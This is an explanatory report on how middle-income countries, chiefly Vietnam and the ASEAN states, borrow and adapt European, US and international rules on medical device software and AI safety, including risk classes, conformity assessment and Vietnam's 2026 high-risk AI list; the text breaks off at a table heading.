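# How middle-income countries adapt imported AI safety rules to their own health systems

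## The rules being borrowed and the health systems that borrow them

Most rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in health care come from the European Union, the United States and an international forum of medical device regulators. Middle-income countries in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa are now using these models to write their own rules, copying some parts, changing others and leaving some out. Their rules have to work in clinics whose staff, languages and equipment differ considerably from those the original drafters had in mind.

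If a clinic in Nairobi or Hanoi wants to use a foreign-built program that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, the rules for judging the program's safety depend on which foreign rules the country has adopted, and in what form. The maker may hold a European certificate or a clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kenya and Vietnam also have their own device regulators, and Vietnam has an AI law.

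The World Bank classifies countries as low-, middle- or high-income by national income per person. Ang (2026), writing in *Fortune*, gives the upper-middle band for the current year as $4,636 to $14,375. ACPE, a US accreditor of pharmacy schools, places Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand in that band in its *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026). Vietnam and the Philippines joined them only in July 2026, as the World Bank reported in *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Kenya is lower-middle-income, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). Of their neighbours, Singapore is high-income and Rwanda is low-income. Income groups are at best a rough guide to health systems. Jordan moved up in the same year largely because its statisticians revised their estimate of the economy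 upward by nearly 10%, which did not improve its hospitals.

### Medical device rules

Software as a medical device means software that itself serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, without being part of a physical device. The definition comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the United States set up in 2011. The forum publishes non-binding documents, and governments decide whether to write them into their own rules, as many non-members have done. Of the middle-income countries covered here, only Brazil was a founder.

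Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker declares. A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. It is not a medical device when a company sells it as a general assistant, but it becomes one when a company puts it in a product that suggests diagnoses to nurses. If nurses ask the general assistant for a diagnosis instead, device law does little to regulate its maker.

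A device's risk class determines how much evidence and checking it needs. Many middle-income regulators use four classes, A to D, with D the highest risk. The forum inherited this scheme from its predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force, which gave as examples a tongue depressor for class A, a hypodermic needle for B, a lung ventilator for C and a heart valve for D. For class A, the maker normally declares on its own that the product meets the rules. For higher classes, an outside body or the regulator examines the maker's evidence, in more depth as the class rises. This check is called the conformity assessment, whoever carries it out.

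Software fits poorly into a scheme developed for devices such as needles and valves, because a program rarely touches the patient and does harm through the decisions people make on its advice. In 2014 the forum therefore published a separate grid in *Software as a Medical Device: Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations*. The grid assigns software a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences the decision.

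| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that distinguishes a bleeding stroke from one caused by a blocked artery, so that a doctor can treat it at once, belongs in category IV. "Driving" management includes triage and using a result to choose the next test. The numerals and letters are separate scales, so a category III program does not automatically fall into class C, and a country that adopts both scales has to match them itself.

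Under a note in the 2014 document, regulators should treat a situation as critical when laypeople use software for a serious condition without support from a specialised professional, which raises the software's category by one. This note matters more in Kenya than in Canada because much of Kenya's primary care involves clinical officers, non-physician clinicians with a three-year diploma who diagnose and treat patients and fall somewhere between specialists and laypeople. The local regulator has to judge whether a tool moves up a category when clinical officers use it, and two regulators could reasonably disagree.

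The forum's 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation requires the maker to show that the software's output has an accepted link to the disease, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients and setting. For the tuberculosis reader, the link between lung shadows and disease rests on decades of radiology and holds anywhere, and a check on the data processing is nearly as transferable. Clinical performance does not transfer in the same way, because a clinic with older X-ray machines, and many patients who have HIV or scars from earlier tuberculosis, may see quite different error rates. This is the reason for local validation, which means testing a tool on the patients, equipment and staff of the place where people will use it.

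In January 2025 the forum added ten principles of good machine learning practice, building on a set that the US, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. Under these short, fairly general principles, makers should test on data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data apart, and monitor models in use for signs of decline. They should also judge the clinician and the software as a team, rather than the software alone. This makes borrowing harder, because a regulator cannot be sure that software that did well with European radiologists will do as well with clinical officers.

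Device rules also require post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product's performance and harms once it is in use. Under EU device law, the maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10 and a serious public health threat within two. This reporting depends on a health worker noticing the error and having somewhere to report it.

### AI law on the European model

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in every sector, from recruitment to policing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act's tiers. The top tier is banned outright and includes systems that score citizens by their social behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems and clinics may use them, but only under the strictest duties. Chatbots and similar systems carry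 a lighter duty to let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Other systems carry no specific duties. General-purpose AI models have a separate chapter, with rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, must run a risk management process, document the design, build in automatic logging, give users proper instructions and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It must also design the system for human oversight, so that a person can check, reject or stop what it proposes or does. The clinic, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

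Article 10 requires providers to take account, in their data, of the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. For a product on the European market, that setting is Europe. A country that copies this requirement into its own law therefore has stronger protection than one that accepts a European certificate, because the copied requirement refers to the copying country's patients.

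### Where the two families meet

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, a few of which concern health: assessing who may receive public health services, sorting emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients. Most medical AI qualifies instead under Article 6(1), which makes an AI system high-risk when it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. For medical devices, these bodies are called "notified bodies", organisations that national governments designate to carry out the assessments.

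In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) published answers to questions about how device law and the AI Act fit together. The guidance includes a table, which the law firm Hogan Lovells reproduces, that makes Article 6(1) simple to apply. Devices in EU classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk because a notified body checks them. The same applies to class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. Other class I devices are not high-risk, because their makers check them without a notified body.

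The EU's device classes correspond roughly to A to D. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts at IIa, and rises to IIb where a bad decision could cause serious harm and to III where it could cause death or irreversible harm. An X-ray reader is therefore at least IIa, so it needs assessment by a notified body and counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act bases that status on the device class and has no separate test of how dangerous such a tool is, so any dispute about whether a tool is high-risk is a dispute about device law.

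The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the application dates of the high-risk duties. For medical devices, the delay is one year.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
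| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Article 6(1), including medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

Late technical standards were a large part of the reason. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical norm whose reference the EU has published, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the European Parliament briefing lists the rest as still in development. A government that put a copy of the Act into force this year would be enforcing duties whose technical details are unfinished.

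The 2026 amendment also spelled out a grace period that an importing regulator could easily miss. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So the European certificate on an X-ray reader that went on sale in 2027 will show a clinic in Hanoi that the product met medical device law, but not whether it complies with the AI Act.

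Medical devices may yet leave this arrangement. Annex I of the Act has two lists of product laws. Products under Section A face the high-risk duties directly. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and the equivalent requirements are supposed to come later through each sector's own law. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed moving the two device regulations from Section A to Section B, as part of a wider reform of device law. CPME (2026), the body that represents European doctors, reprints the wording in its own proposed amendments.

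A parallel argument ran through the talks on the 2026 amendment. By the account of MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, the Parliament wanted to fold the AI duties into device law while the Council of member states preferred to keep both laws running side by side. In the final text only machinery moved to Section B. Industry's case for moving devices too is that makers would have one compliance path instead of two. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper, objected that devices would keep the high-risk label and lose the duties that give it meaning. The TÜV-Verband, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), repeated the warning on 30 September, when the device reform was before the EU's health ministers. (Its members are testing companies, so they have an interest in the outcome.)

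The disagreement is over whether device law would reproduce the AI Act's requirements in full and on time. For machinery, the amendment obliges the Commission to carry them over by 2 August 2028. Without an equally firm obligation for devices, the campaigners' worry looks largely right. Even if devices stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. Other countries are therefore copying European rules for medical AI that are still changing.

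### Three ways to import a rule

Among the countries here, Vietnam has gone furthest in copying the text of a law, with a European-style AI law and a short list of high-risk uses for health. Copying is quick, the parts of the text fit together, and foreign companies can reuse files they prepare for Europe. But the text refers to institutions that the copying country may not have. Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, for example, whether a product is high-risk depends on whether a notified body must check it. A country with no such bodies has to substitute another test, such as a list of uses or the local device class. A copy also doesn't update when the original changes, so any country that borrowed the 2024 definition of "safety component" now has a broader one than the EU, whose 2026 text leaves out functions that only assist the user or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger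 health.

Adopting international device classes is a more modest form of borrowing, because the country takes only the class letters or the risk grid and decides on each product itself. Manufacturers gain a common vocabulary, and the regulator can compare its assessment of a product with assessments elsewhere. The regulator still needs reviewers who can tell whether software "drives" or merely "informs" a clinical decision, and manufacturers have good reason to say that theirs only informs.

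The method that takes the least work is reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment to make its own decision but remains responsible for it. South Africa uses approvals granted abroad in this way. The foreign authority whose approvals a country accepts as evidence is called its reference regulator, and is most often the FDA or the European system. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed reliance in its 2021 guidance on good reliance practices. The practice is sound because a small agency gains little by repeating a review that a large one has done well.

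A foreign review may cover less than the borrowing regulator needs. Most AI devices on the FDA's public list reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial in patients. The clearance also applies to a stated use by stated users, who may be American radiologists. A regulator who relies on it to approve use by nurses in a rural clinic is approving a use that the FDA did not assess.

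Most countries mix these methods, so someone has to work out how the borrowed rules fit together. For example, a country that copies an AI law and also relies on the FDA for devices needs to decide whether FDA clearance satisfies the AI law's conformity assessment, because FDA reviewers did not check the product against the European list of duties. If the law doesn't address this, the decision falls to whichever official handles the first application.

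### What the World Health Organization recommends

WHO's guidance is not binding, but it gives governments a starting point other than European or American law. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles, including human autonomy, transparency and equity. It warns that systems trained mainly on data from high-income countries may perform badly for people elsewhere. It also describes contextual bias, in which a system recommends a treatment that is right for a well-equipped hospital but that a rural clinic cannot supply. A system could pass every accuracy test in its home country and still have this bias.

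*Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2023) is closer to a regulator's daily work, covering documentation, risk management over a product's whole life, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation among regulators, makers and health workers. WHO matches the evidence it recommends to a tool's risk. It treats randomised trials as the gold standard for comparing clinical performance, above all for the highest-risk tools, and suggests prospective testing in real use for others, with closer monitoring after launch where the risk is high. The list is demanding for a poorer country, but flexible enough that a ministry can begin with the riskiest tools.

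In January 2024 WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and can produce several kinds of output. These models are hard to regulate under device rules because one model can perform many medical tasks that its maker never declared. WHO divides responsibility among a model's developers, the companies that build health services on it and the institutions that use it. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care "as resources permit", and that they require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. It also wants governments to fund public computing power and datasets, so that developers outside a few rich companies can take part.

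The condition about resources matters because a ministry with nobody to assess ordinary diagnostic software will not have anybody to assess a general model. WHO also argues that countries at every income level should help write international rules for these models, which so far has happened less than the volume of borrowing might suggest.

### What a borrowed rule takes for granted

European and American rules developed alongside the people who administer them, but a country that imports the rules does not get those people. They are scarce even in the EU, where about fifty notified bodies were designated to assess medical devices for 27 countries in 2025, and manufacturers complained of queues.

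The best available measure of review capacity is WHO's grading of national medicines regulators, from one to four, where three means a stable and well-functioning system. By the end of 2024, eight African countries had reached level three for medicines or vaccines, including South Africa but not Kenya. Vietnam and Thailand reached it for vaccines in 2021, and Singapore reached level four in 2022. In Latin America, the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office, has long used its own scheme, in which Brazil and Mexico count as regional reference authorities and Peru does not. All of these grades concern medicines and vaccines. An agency can be very good at inspecting vaccine plants and still employ nobody who can judge a machine learning study, so the grades probably overstate its capacity to review software.

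Local test data are even scarcer. In a 2022 review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Celi and colleagues traced the datasets behind clinical AI papers from 2019 and found that about 41% came from the United States and about 14% from China. The rest of the world, including all three regions, supplied the remaining 45% or so.

Incident reporting is harder to count. Ampadu and colleagues (2016) found that less than 1% of the reports in WHO's global database of suspected drug reactions came from Africa. Their figure is old and covers medicines, but faulty software is probably reported no more readily than faulty drugs, because a wrong suggestion on a screen leaves no tablet to examine.

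Health systems also differ in how many clinicians they have. Ahmat and colleagues (2022), in *BMJ Global Health*, found 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people across WHO's African region in 2018, below the 4.45 that WHO treats as the minimum for universal health coverage. Only four of the region's 47 countries passed that mark, including South Africa. Kenya has roughly two doctors per 10,000 people, Indonesia about five, Vietnam about 12 and Brazil about 28, according to national figures from the past few years. Within Brazil, the number ranges from more than 60 in the Federal District around the capital to about 13 in the north-eastern state of Maranhão.

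Human oversight means something different at each of these levels. In a São Paulo hospital, a rule that a physician must confirm the AI's suggestion takes a few minutes to follow. In a Kenyan primary care clinic, the most senior person present is often a clinical officer, so either the same rule would keep the tool out of the clinic or staff would tick the box and ignore it.

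## Vietnam: a European-style AI law with a short list for health

Vietnam set out its AI rules in three binding texts. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government added detail in Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May. Decision 33/2026 contains the list of high-risk systems. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed it on 30 June, and it took effect on 15 August. Systems already in use have until 2027 to comply. Article 6 of the law names health care as a sector that needs stricter management. Two of the 46 entries on the high-risk list concern health, and both are about robots.

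### What the law takes from Europe

*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes many of the law's concepts as taken from the EU AI Act. The English translation by the Vietnamese legal database LuatVietnam, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), supports this. It uses nearly the same wording as the EU Act to define an AI system as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Providers and deployers also have the same roles as in the EU Act.

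The law has 35 articles, compared with 113 in the EU Act, and Article 14 condenses the European duties for high-risk systems into about a page. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The deployer must use the system only for its intended purpose and ensure that its staff can still intervene.

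Vietnam's shorter version omits the EU Act's duty to take account of the geographical setting of use. It requires only that data be of good quality "within technical capabilities" and suit the intended purpose. An inspector could argue that foreign X-rays do not suit the purpose of diagnosing Vietnamese patients, but the text does not oblige a company to test its system on Vietnamese patients. Article 14 also sets no separate requirement for accuracy. The closest provision is Article 6, which lists patient safety and "reliability in real-world use conditions" among the aims for health care and leaves ministries to write the detail.

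The October 2025 draft, which VIBonline's *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO* (2025) reproduces, defined general-purpose models as highly general models that can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the base for other applications. The law as passed has no such definition and no chapter of duties for the models' makers. It mentions these models only as something the state wants to build, with Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages as a priority.

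### Three tiers, and who assigns them

Article 9 sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. The provider classifies its own system before it goes into use, and can ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance if the risk level is unclear. A hospital can adopt the provider's classification, but if it modifies the system in a way that raises the risk, it must work with the provider to reclassify it.

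| Tier | Test | Before use | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Can cause significant damage to life, health, rights, or public or national interests | Classification dossier, notice to the ministry, conformity assessment | Periodic inspection, and inspection on signs of a violation |
| Medium | Can confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Classification dossier, notice to the ministry | Reports, sample tests or independent assessment |
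| Low | Everything else | Self-classification only | Inspection after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it |

The high-risk tier covers systems that could cause harm. The medium tier covers systems that could deceive people, much like the EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A program that reads chest X-rays for a radiologist deceives nobody, so if it is not high-risk, it is low-risk. Its provider then does not have to notify the ministry, and has to explain the system only if there are signs of a violation or of harm to someone's interests. A chatbot that answers patients' questions would usually be medium-risk, so its provider would have more paperwork than the provider of a low-risk X-ray program.

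Taken alone, Article 9 would make the X-ray reader high-risk, because a missed cancer is significant damage to health. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes the classification this way, as based on several factors, including potential harm to life and health. But another law firm's analysis, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), concludes that only systems on the list carry the high-risk duties. The second reading is probably right, because Article 13 has the prime minister draw up the list and Decision 33 treats Article 9 as a criterion for inclusion. Still, the ministry can order a provider to reclassify a system, and nothing in the law clearly stops an official from citing Article 9 when doing so.

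### What high-risk status brings

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone uses it and again after any significant change. A registered or recognised outside body must assess the systems that the list marks for certification. Providers of other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Article 13 does not allow a European certificate or an FDA clearance to replace the assessment, but a treaty could change this, since Article 32 encourages mutual recognition of assessments between countries.

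The provider must also run a risk management system. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* reports that Article 15 of Decree 142 ties that system to the AI's purpose, scale of use and level of risk. A foreign provider needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If its product requires certification, it needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

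Vietnam's law departs furthest from the EU Act on liability, since the EU Act contains no compensation rule. Under Article 29, when a high-risk system causes damage although everyone managed and used it properly, the deployer must still compensate the injured person. When a hospital uses the system, the hospital is the deployer, and it can reclaim the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this. The exceptions are damage that the injured person caused entirely and on purpose, and force majeure or emergencies. Tilleke & Gibbins correctly describe the liability as applying even when the provider is fully compliant, but a reader could take this to mean that the provider pays first. A provincial hospital buying a robot from a large foreign manufacturer may not have the bargaining power to get a reimbursement clause into the contract.

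This liability does not apply to unlisted tools. A patient whose tuberculosis the software missed would have to rely on the ordinary civil law on damages, which normally means showing that somebody broke a rule. However, Article 12 requires developers, providers, deployers and users of tools in all tiers to report serious incidents, including significant damage to health. They would therefore have to report any failures of the X-ray reader that they notice.

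### The two health entries

Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports 46 entries: 31 for transport, seven for ethnic affairs and religion, three for education, two each for health and banking, and one for court proceedings. Of the transport entries, 25 deal only with aviation, including software that assigns aircraft to stands and boarding gates without an employee's approval.

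The government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, gives the official names of the health entries in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). Both begin with "Hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo hỗ trợ phẫu thuật/rô-bốt phẫu thuật" (an AI system supporting surgery, or a surgical robot). One entry has only these words, while the other adds in brackets that it is a system of machinery and robotic equipment ("Hệ thống máy móc, thiết bị rô-bốt") using AI for automatic control ("sử dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo điều khiển tự động").

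Each entry applies only under certain conditions, so the names alone are misleading. The English translation of the appendix, Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gives the conditions as follows.

- **Surgical support.** The AI is part of a robot that "directly participates in surgical intervention or provides guidance for operative procedures". It is part of a fully autonomous robot, or of an intelligent one that "performs tasks in place of human actions".
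- **Automatic treatment.** The AI is part of a robot that itself treats the patient's body, on a physician's order. It works "without requiring confirmation from a healthcare professional for each adjustment of parameters".

Short English summaries omit most of this. Tilleke & Gibbins reduce the pair to "AI-assisted surgical systems and autonomous AI-powered surgical robots". The translated conditions require the AI to be inside a robot, so they exclude planning software on a surgeon's laptop, which a reader of the summary might think is covered. The summary also describes both entries as surgical, but the conditions for the automatic-treatment entry do not mention surgery. That entry could plausibly cover a robotic radiotherapy machine that adjusts its own beam.

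It is unclear from the translation whether a system must meet both conditions in an entry or just one, whereas the banking entry on automatic credit decisions joins its conditions with "and". Requiring both makes sense for automatic treatment. For surgical support, requiring both would exclude every robot that a surgeon steers by hand, while requiring just one would include any such robot with an AI component.

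The distinction between the entries also decides the assessment route. For surgical support, the appendix allows self-assessment or assessment by a hired body. Automatic treatment requires certification, the strictest route, which applies to only six of the 46 entries. A single machine might fit both descriptions. Lao Dong's *Vietnam for the first time has an AI robot* reports that Tam Anh Hospital had used a joint-replacement robot, the CUVIS-Joint, in 20 operations after the Ho Chi Minh City health department licensed it. The newspaper describes the robot as fully autonomous. If it cuts bone to a surgeon's plan without the surgeon confirming each adjustment, its maker has to find out whether self-assessment is enough.

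Surgical and treatment robots already in use before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and may operate in the meantime unless an authority finds a risk of serious damage. Robots that enter use in the six months after 15 August must comply by 1 March 2027. Those introduced later must be assessed before first use, as Article 13 requires. The EU's own high-risk duties for medical devices now start in August 2028, so Vietnam will enforce European-style duties on newly introduced surgical robots about seventeen months before Europe does, and on those already in use about eleven months before.

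Health AI systems that are not on the list and were running before March 2026 also have until 1 September 2027 to meet the law's general duties, such as classification and labelling.

### How diagnostic software dropped out

Vietnam Law Magazine's *AI applications with great social impacts to face stricter oversight* describes a much wider early draft of the list, which the Ministry of Science and Technology put out for public comment. The draft included systems that help with medical diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of health resources. A separate category, based on scale, covered systems running in two or more provinces or affecting more than 50,000 users. A widely used AI tool for reading X-rays would probably have been high-risk under either category.

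Another report from the same magazine, *Ministry of Science and Technology to define high-risk AI categories*, describes the narrower approach. Neither report is dated, but the wide draft probably came first. A ministry institute was asking for proposed entries for the high-risk list, each with a name and conditions for applying it. Its health example covered AI that recommends treatment plans or decides on invasive procedures, but only where the system decides or acts without independent oversight by a clinician. The ministry's draft decree suggested exempting systems whose decisions a person can review and reject before they take effect, and systems that offer analysis or recommendations for reference only.

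Most diagnostic software fits that last exemption, at least formally, because a doctor signs the report. Decision 33 kept this approach. Many of its entries apply only when nobody approves the output, and the air traffic management entry expressly excludes systems that only give recommendations or alerts.

The exemption makes sense only if the doctor actually checks the program's output. If a radiologist has several hundred films to read in a day, a program that marks most of them normal is in effect making those decisions. Under the EU Act, automation bias is a reason to impose duties on systems with a human in the loop, but the Vietnamese drafts would lift such duties because a human is involved.

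Even if one accepts the exemption, the list omits a use that meets its own idea of high risk. It has no entry for a cancer screening program that sends patients home with a negative result without any human reading, although such a program acts alone on a matter of health. The list does include software that allocates aircraft stands without approval.

The wide draft also raised the option of listing systems "whose risks cannot be fully managed under existing regulations". That criterion provides the best defence of the final list, which is that medical device law already covers diagnostic software.

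### Whether device rules fill the gap

Vietnam regulates medical devices under Decree 98/2021, which took effect on 1 January 2022 and has since been amended. Its definition of a medical device includes software, so a program that its owner intends for diagnosis needs a circulation number before sale. The decree uses the same four classes, A to D, as Vietnam's neighbours in Southeast Asia. For class A and B devices, the company files a declaration of the standards it applies with a provincial health department. For C and D, the Ministry of Health examines a technical dossier that includes clinical evidence and decides whether to register the product.

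The defence therefore works for software in class C or D, because someone with medical expertise reviews the evidence beforehand. The AI law's self-assessment route would not guarantee this.

Oversight is much weaker for class B devices. A 2022 circular classifies powered devices largely by the energy they deliver to the body and by whether they monitor vital functions in patients who may be in immediate danger. Software that interprets a finished image does neither, so software that reads X-rays could easily land in class B. In Europe a notified body would have to check the same product, but Vietnam requires a declaration for class B, and officials would normally look at the evidence only if they inspected later.

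General chatbots fall outside medical device law, as they do elsewhere. Vietnam's 2023 law on medical examination and treatment reserves diagnosis and prescribing for licensed practitioners. This restrains clinics from replacing doctors with a language model, but does little about patients who ask one for medical advice at home.

Device law also focuses on the company that sells the product. Under the AI law, hospitals must supervise high-risk systems and keep staff able to intervene, and no-fault compensation applies to these systems too. An X-ray reader in class B has neither a prior review of its evidence nor these protections once in use. A surgical robot has both. It normally sits in a higher device class and may also need a health department's licence, as at Tam Anh. The list's two health entries are therefore in areas where existing rules were already strongest, which is a poor fit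 if the aim was to cover risks that those rules miss.

*Ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo trong y tế*, a November 2026 article in the Vietnam Fatherland Front's newspaper, Đại Đoàn Kết, named the dangers of medical AI as algorithms that are hard to explain, unrepresentative data and errors in real use. All of these apply at least as much to diagnostic software as to robots.

### Limited capacity, or European form without the coverage

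There is a reasonable case for the short list. Vietnam had to set up a portal, a database and a system of assessment bodies within months, and each listed system adds inspections. Narrow entries with explicit conditions are easier to enforce than a phrase like "significant damage". The prime minister can lengthen the list by decision, without going back to the National Assembly. Even the EU, which has far more reviewers, has delayed its duties for medical devices. The health ministry also wants more AI in hospitals. In *AI is the bright future of high-quality healthcare*, an interview with Giang, Deputy Minister Nguyen Tri Thuc presents AI as a key way to raise the health system's capacity. Hospitals might well not buy an AI system that reads X-rays if they had to pay for its errors even when nobody was at fault.

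A foreign observer could read the law the opposite way. It sets out risk tiers, conformity assessment, human oversight and penalties in familiar European terms, so the observer would expect it to cover diagnostic software, as European law covers most of it. In Vietnam, the software's maker can truthfully state that the product is not high-risk under the AI law, and a hospital manager may take this to mean that the product has been assessed as safe.

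Limited capacity could explain a short list, but it doesn't explain well why this one has 25 entries on aviation and leaves out diagnosis. Forty of the 46 entries allow self-assessment, so adding diagnostic tools on the same terms would have required some inspections by officials but no prior reviews. The uneven count may simply reflect which authorities sent in detailed proposals. One transport entry refers to the Ministry of Construction's own procedures, which suggests that the ministry wrote the entry itself. The wish to see hospitals adopt AI is a more convincing reason for leaving diagnosis out, though no official seems to have given it.

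The Ministry of Health could close much of the gap without amending Decision 33, because Article 6 of the law allows ministries to set their own safety requirements and deployment conditions for AI in their sectors. A circular could require makers of diagnostic software to show results on Vietnamese patients, or move image-reading programs into class C so that the ministry examines their evidence before sale.

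## Southeast Asia's voluntary AI guidance and shared device rules

Vietnam has passed an AI law, but Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have not. These three countries govern health AI through voluntary general AI guidance and medical device rules that manufacturers must follow. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a regional model for each.

### The AI guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in early February 2024. The guide is for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend rather than generate text or images (ASEAN, 2024). It covers all kinds of commercial use, has no chapter on health and does not change national law.

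A hospital that chose to follow Southeast Asia's voluntary AI guidance would set up a governing body, such as an ethics board, and decide which staff are responsible for each AI system. It would use a template in an annex to assess each system's risk, then decide how closely people should supervise it. With a human "in the loop", a person makes the final decision. With a human "over the loop", a person monitors the system and can step in, and with a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone. The hospital would also tell patients when it uses AI. If it used a program that predicts cardiac arrest, it would show doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most influenced the prediction. Under the guidance, developers should make sure that their training and test data are representative.

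The hospital does all of this on its own authority. It grades its own risk, does not send the completed template to anyone, and has no accuracy threshold for deciding when a diagnostic tool is too poor to use.

In January 2025, ASEAN (2025) added a supplement on generative AI to its voluntary guidance. The supplement is mostly policy recommendations for governments, so it offers little to a hospital whose doctors already use chatbots. Its contents list has a heading for "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which leaves the most capable models for later.

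### The device directive

The ASEAN Medical Device Directive is binding. The members' economic ministers signed it in Bangkok on 21 November 2014, and it includes a procedure for settling disputes over its meaning. Article 1 requires each member to take "all necessary measures" so that only devices that conform to the agreement reach its market (ASEAN, 2014).

The directive requires a manufacturer to show that its device meets common principles of safety and performance, place it in class A, B, C or D, submit a dossier in a common format and report serious incidents after sale. It does not create a regional approval, so a company that wants to sell a chest X-ray reader in Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok must register it three times, with largely the same papers. Hospitals have almost no duties under the directive.

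ASEAN's common device classes fit software badly. Vietnam's circular follows the same rules and could place software that reads X-rays in class B. Where ASEAN members might classify a product differently, they can agree on a class and add the product to a shared list. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority publishes the list in *Harmonised Classification of Medical Devices in ASEAN* (2025). It includes the artificial pancreas, in which software links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The list settles the class of each product on it, but a committee that reviews products one at a time will struggle to keep up with diagnostic software.

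### Singapore as a source of text

Much of the ASEAN guide comes from Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, whose second edition dates from January 2020. Both documents have four parts with the same titles in the same order, including "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making". The three kinds of "loop" also come from Singapore's framework, which illustrates the first with a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision. A footnote in the ASEAN guide cites the framework, but only as one example of existing work.

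The generative AI supplement's nine recommendations are also generally similar to those in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The last two headings, on safety and alignment research and on AI for the public good, are nearly identical in the two documents.

Singapore also has guidance written for health care, which ASEAN did not adopt. Its health ministry, its device regulator and the public health system's IT agency issued the *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines* in 2021, with separate good practices for developers and for the hospitals that use their products. The regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), covers the area that the directive handles worst. A list of health technology rules from Duke-NUS, a Singapore medical school, includes HSA's 2025 guidelines on the risk classes of software and on when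 clinical decision support (software that advises health workers on diagnosis or treatment) counts as a device. ASEAN instead copied a framework for companies in general. That is understandable for a document by digital ministers, but a hospital manager in Surabaya would have found the health care guidelines more useful.

### Where the national rules stand

| Country | General AI guidance in place | In preparation in late 2026 |
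|---|---|---|
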